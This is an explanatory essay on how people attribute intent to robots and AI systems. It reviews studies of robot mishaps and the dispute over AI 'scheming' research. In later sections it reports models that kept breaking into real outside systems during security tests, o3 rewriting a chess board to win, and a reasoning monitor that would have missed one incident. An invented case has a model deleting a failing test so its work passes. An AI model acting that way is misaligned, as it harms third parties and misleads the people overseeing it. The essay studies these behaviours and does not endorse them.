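Rosset's sentences all describe people. A reader who wrongly judges that a woman broke a vase on purpose is still right that she has goals. With machines, people can make a more basic mistake by treating something that has no goals as if it had them. Evidence that people make one of these mistakes is not evidence that they make the other. For example, someone who thinks a household robot wants to please its owner may still think it broke a vase by accident.

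*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes evolutionary accounts of why people see agents and purposes that aren't there. Justin Barrett proposed that people detect agents too readily because a false alarm does less harm than a missed threat, which is much the same reason Moore and Pope gave for seeing too much intent. Lisdorf adapted this idea to explain why people also tend to read purposes into ambiguous events. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move on a screen described pursuit, conflict and escape.

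People can describe something as having a mental state without believing that it really has one. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, give the example of Donald Duck. Viewers understand that he is angry with the chipmunks who want his pancakes, even though they know he doesn't exist.

### Robots and mishaps

In an early comparison of people and robots, Thellman and colleagues showed 90 students pictures of either a person or a humanoid robot in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis makes a fantastic cake" and "Ellis breaks a glass". On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the person's behaviour 4.14 for intentionality and the robot's 4.16.

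These averages are nearly equal, but the robot's good behaviours scored lower than the person's (5.00 against 5.40). Since half of the behaviours were good and half bad, the bad ones must have averaged about 3.3 for the robot and 2.9 for the person. Thellman and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of this difference, but their averages show that it is the one given here. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .067).

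For the doctoral dissertation *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, Zerka (2023) gave Rosset's task to members of a Polish online panel. Each participant saw a picture of either a man called Robert, a humanoid robot or a mechanical robot, and then judged 22 sentences about the man or robot shown. Half of the groups had 2.4 seconds per sentence and the others had no deadline. The table gives the results for the 206 people in the analysis. The last column shows how much extra guessing would fully explain each change, calculated in the same way as for Eisenkoeck's replication.

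| Kind of sentence | No deadline | 2.4 seconds | Extra guessing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically accidental | 25.4% | 35.6% | 41% |
| Typically intentional | 69.0% | 52.0% | 89% |
| Control, plainly deliberate | 85.5% | 67.5% | 51% |
| Control, plainly accidental | 8.8% | 22.1% | 32% |

All four scores moved towards 50% again, and a default of judging actions intentional can't explain the two that fell. The score for typically intentional sentences fell below the roughly 61% expected if people had guessed on them as often as on the typically accidental ones. A second experiment, in which 272 people judged only robots, showed a similar pattern, but it isn't an independent replication because Zerka reused two of its four hurried groups from the first.

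The clearer result is that people called more of the typically accidental actions deliberate when a robot performed them than when Robert did, with or without a deadline. Eisenkoeck and Moore found the same difference in 2017. The deadline raised the score by a similar amount for Robert and the robots, so there is no sign that it makes people see extra intent in robots in particular.

The difference may also be limited to mishaps. In Zerka's pilot, 55% of people said Robert had kicked the dog on purpose, but only 19% said the same of the robot. For setting the house on fire, the figures were 42% and 21%. She left both sentences out of the experiments because too many people thought Robert had acted on purpose.

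Zerka suggests that a robot's mishap looks more deliberate than a man's because people expect machines not to make mistakes, so if a robot burns a meal, they assume it was following its program. In that case, "on purpose" may refer to the programmer's purpose, and these participants would not be attributing any wishes to the robot. Asking them whose purpose they had in mind would help settle this.

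In *Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, a position paper for a 2025 workshop, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi predict that a robot's error will seem more deliberate if the robot looks human. In earlier studies that they review, people saw more intent in humanoid robots that cheated at games, and treated an obviously mechanical malfunction as a glitch. Esposito and colleagues write that nobody had compared a humanoid and a mechanical robot making the same error. Zerka had come close. Her participants judged the same mishaps beside a picture of either a humanoid or a mechanical robot, and she found no significant difference. But a small still picture is a weak test, and people who watch a robot drop a vase might react differently.

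### Knowledge and desire

When people attribute thoughts to a machine, they may be speaking loosely. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this in *Guilty Artificial Minds* with 513 Americans, who read about a potato grower called Jarvis that used a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot "which can make its own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

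Participants attributed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three kinds of Jarvis. They then rated four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. People speaking figuratively should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot. Participants didn't, so Stuart and Kneer conclude that they were attributing knowledge to the robot literally.

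The study's design supports only a weaker conclusion. The story itself stated "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed that the robot knew may just have been repeating it. They also rated each wording separately, so they could accept both "knew" and "had information". When another researcher, Banks, asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no.

The ratings of desire are more informative, because the story didn't say what Jarvis wanted. On average, participants in every condition disagreed that Jarvis, whether a person or a robot, wanted to pollute the groundwater. They could think the robot knew about the harm without thinking the harm was its purpose.

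Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when its fertilizer made people ill than when it did no harm. They suggest that real damage makes people look for a human to hold responsible. If so, people's judgments about a machine's mind depend partly on what they want to use those judgments for.

### The intentional stance

Someone who doubts that a machine has goals can still sensibly treat it as if it did. In Daniel Dennett's example, a chess computer's opponent could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but both methods are too complicated to be practical. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and work out its best move, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

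The same reasoning applies to language models, whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading through billions of numerical settings. But people who treat a robot like a person may expect abilities it lacks, and may go from thinking "it behaves as if it wanted this" to thinking "it wants this". Language makes this shift easier. Freire and colleagues point out that a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the grammatical place of a speaker, and grammar of this kind may also affect judgments of intent about people.

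Dennett's intentional stance is useful only to the extent that it predicts behaviour. Someone who says that a chess computer wants to win is predicting that it will answer a new threat with a good defence. Likewise, someone who says that a language model wants to deceive its users should be able to predict something about how it will behave in situations other than the one that prompted the remark.

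### The dispute over AI "scheming"

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI researchers often skip this step. They criticize studies of "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want.

Research on intent in AI systems has been compared with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her teachers recorded such successes without asking how often they would happen by chance. Herb Terrace then logged every sign his chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it, and that one 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

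Summerfield and colleagues' AI examples include a clear case in which researchers may have mistaken an accident for a deliberate act. The researchers had models play chess against a strong program and counted attempts to hack the game. The model o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim of cheating. But the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might just have played badly.

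In other examples, the experimenters supplied the goals. Researchers may tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, they may report that it resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also informed that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.

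Some researchers might object that a single example is enough to show that something dangerous is possible. One reply is to compare this to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. To know whether the player is cheating or made a mistake, we need to see whether it keeps happening. Repetition does matter for establishing a tendency, but one well-documented case can still show that a model is capable of a behavior.

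Another objection is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weaker evidence for it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the seriousness of a danger shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence. That is a good answer about what to believe, but it doesn't settle what to do. If missing real misbehaviour would do harm M, a needless precaution would do harm F, and the probability of misbehaviour is p, then the precaution is worth taking when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p is greater than F/(F + M). If missing misbehaviour would be 99 times as harmful as a needless precaution, a probability above 1% is enough. A laboratory can therefore restrict a model while saying openly that it probably isn't scheming.

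A third objection is that models sometimes write out their plans in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering. Summerfield and colleagues find this suggestive, but warn that the text may only partly reflect how the model reached its answer. Their warning is mainly about researchers seeing too much intent, but relying on a model's words can also make its behaviour look more innocent than it is.

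### The Claude incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It added a fourth in a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

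Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

What changed its view was partly a set of reruns. Researchers restarted a model from some point in the record, after editing the evidence in front of it, and looked at whether its actions changed. Each of the three models that they studied in depth responded differently:

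- Claude Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that it was not made it acknowledge possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.
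- An internal research model had stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real. In most reruns it carried on, so its restraint may have been luck.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had recklessly kept working on it even when this could do harm. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has also given the evaluation group METR wide access to investigate independently.

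"By accident" doesn't describe this behaviour well, because the models worked towards breaking in for hours, and when Anthropic recreated one such situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. But nothing suggests that the models were trying to harm outsiders, so "on purpose" doesn't fit that harm either. Malle and Knobe's five conditions, which include a desire for the outcome, don't separately cover someone who doesn't want a harm but carries on despite signs that it may follow. Rosset's participants could mark only "on purpose" or "by accident", so they would have had no suitable answer for this case.

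Automated monitors can make the same mistake as human readers. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks models' written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that nothing was real.

### Testing for a goal

Anthropic's reruns resemble a test that follows from the formal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Under that definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action guaranteed the outcome.

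In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If the payment is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, the fire brings him 6 and doing nothing brings him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would bring him 10, which is more than the fire brings, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, doing nothing would still bring him 0, which is less than the fire brings, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Where an agent has several reasons, the definition counts as intended only the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test together, which excludes side effects.

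No one can directly observe how much a language model values an outcome, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test for intent, which fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. One program had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level, and it seemed to be pursuing the coin. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the program still headed for the far end, so the coin was not its goal.

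The test can mislead if the change also gives the model new information. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 may have recognized what the text was about only when the user named the explosive, so it would be naive to conclude from the refusal that it had intended to teach the user.

The test can help distinguish a purpose from an accident, but passing it doesn't show that a system has a mind. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm, and Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems.

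Here is an invented example. A programmer asks an AI system to repair some software until all the automatic tests pass. The system reports success, and the programmer finds that one test is missing. A colleague writes: "The model deleted the failing test." This sounds like cheating, but the system may have classed the test as out of date, or a routine clean-up command may have removed the file. Each explanation predicts a different response to the same three changes:

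| Change | To get a passing result | Because the test looked out of date | Through a clean-up command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test no longer counts towards the result | Deletions stop | Deletions continue | Deletions continue |
| The instructions say the test is current | Deletions continue | Deletions stop | Deletions continue |
| The clean-up command skips test files | Deletions continue | Deletions continue | Deletions stop |

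The programmer should run each version many times, because a single result may be due to chance, and should try an irrelevant change of similar length, in case any new sentence alters the behaviour. The programmer could also make the file impossible to delete. If the system is trying to get a passing result, it should then look for another way to get one, such as writing code that produces only the answers the test expects.

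If the passing result turns out to be the goal, the programmer can tell the system that the test protects customers' data. If the system still deletes the test just as often, that would show that the risk of losing the data doesn't stop it, not that it wants to lose the data. What Anthropic found in Mythos 5 is closer to the first explanation.
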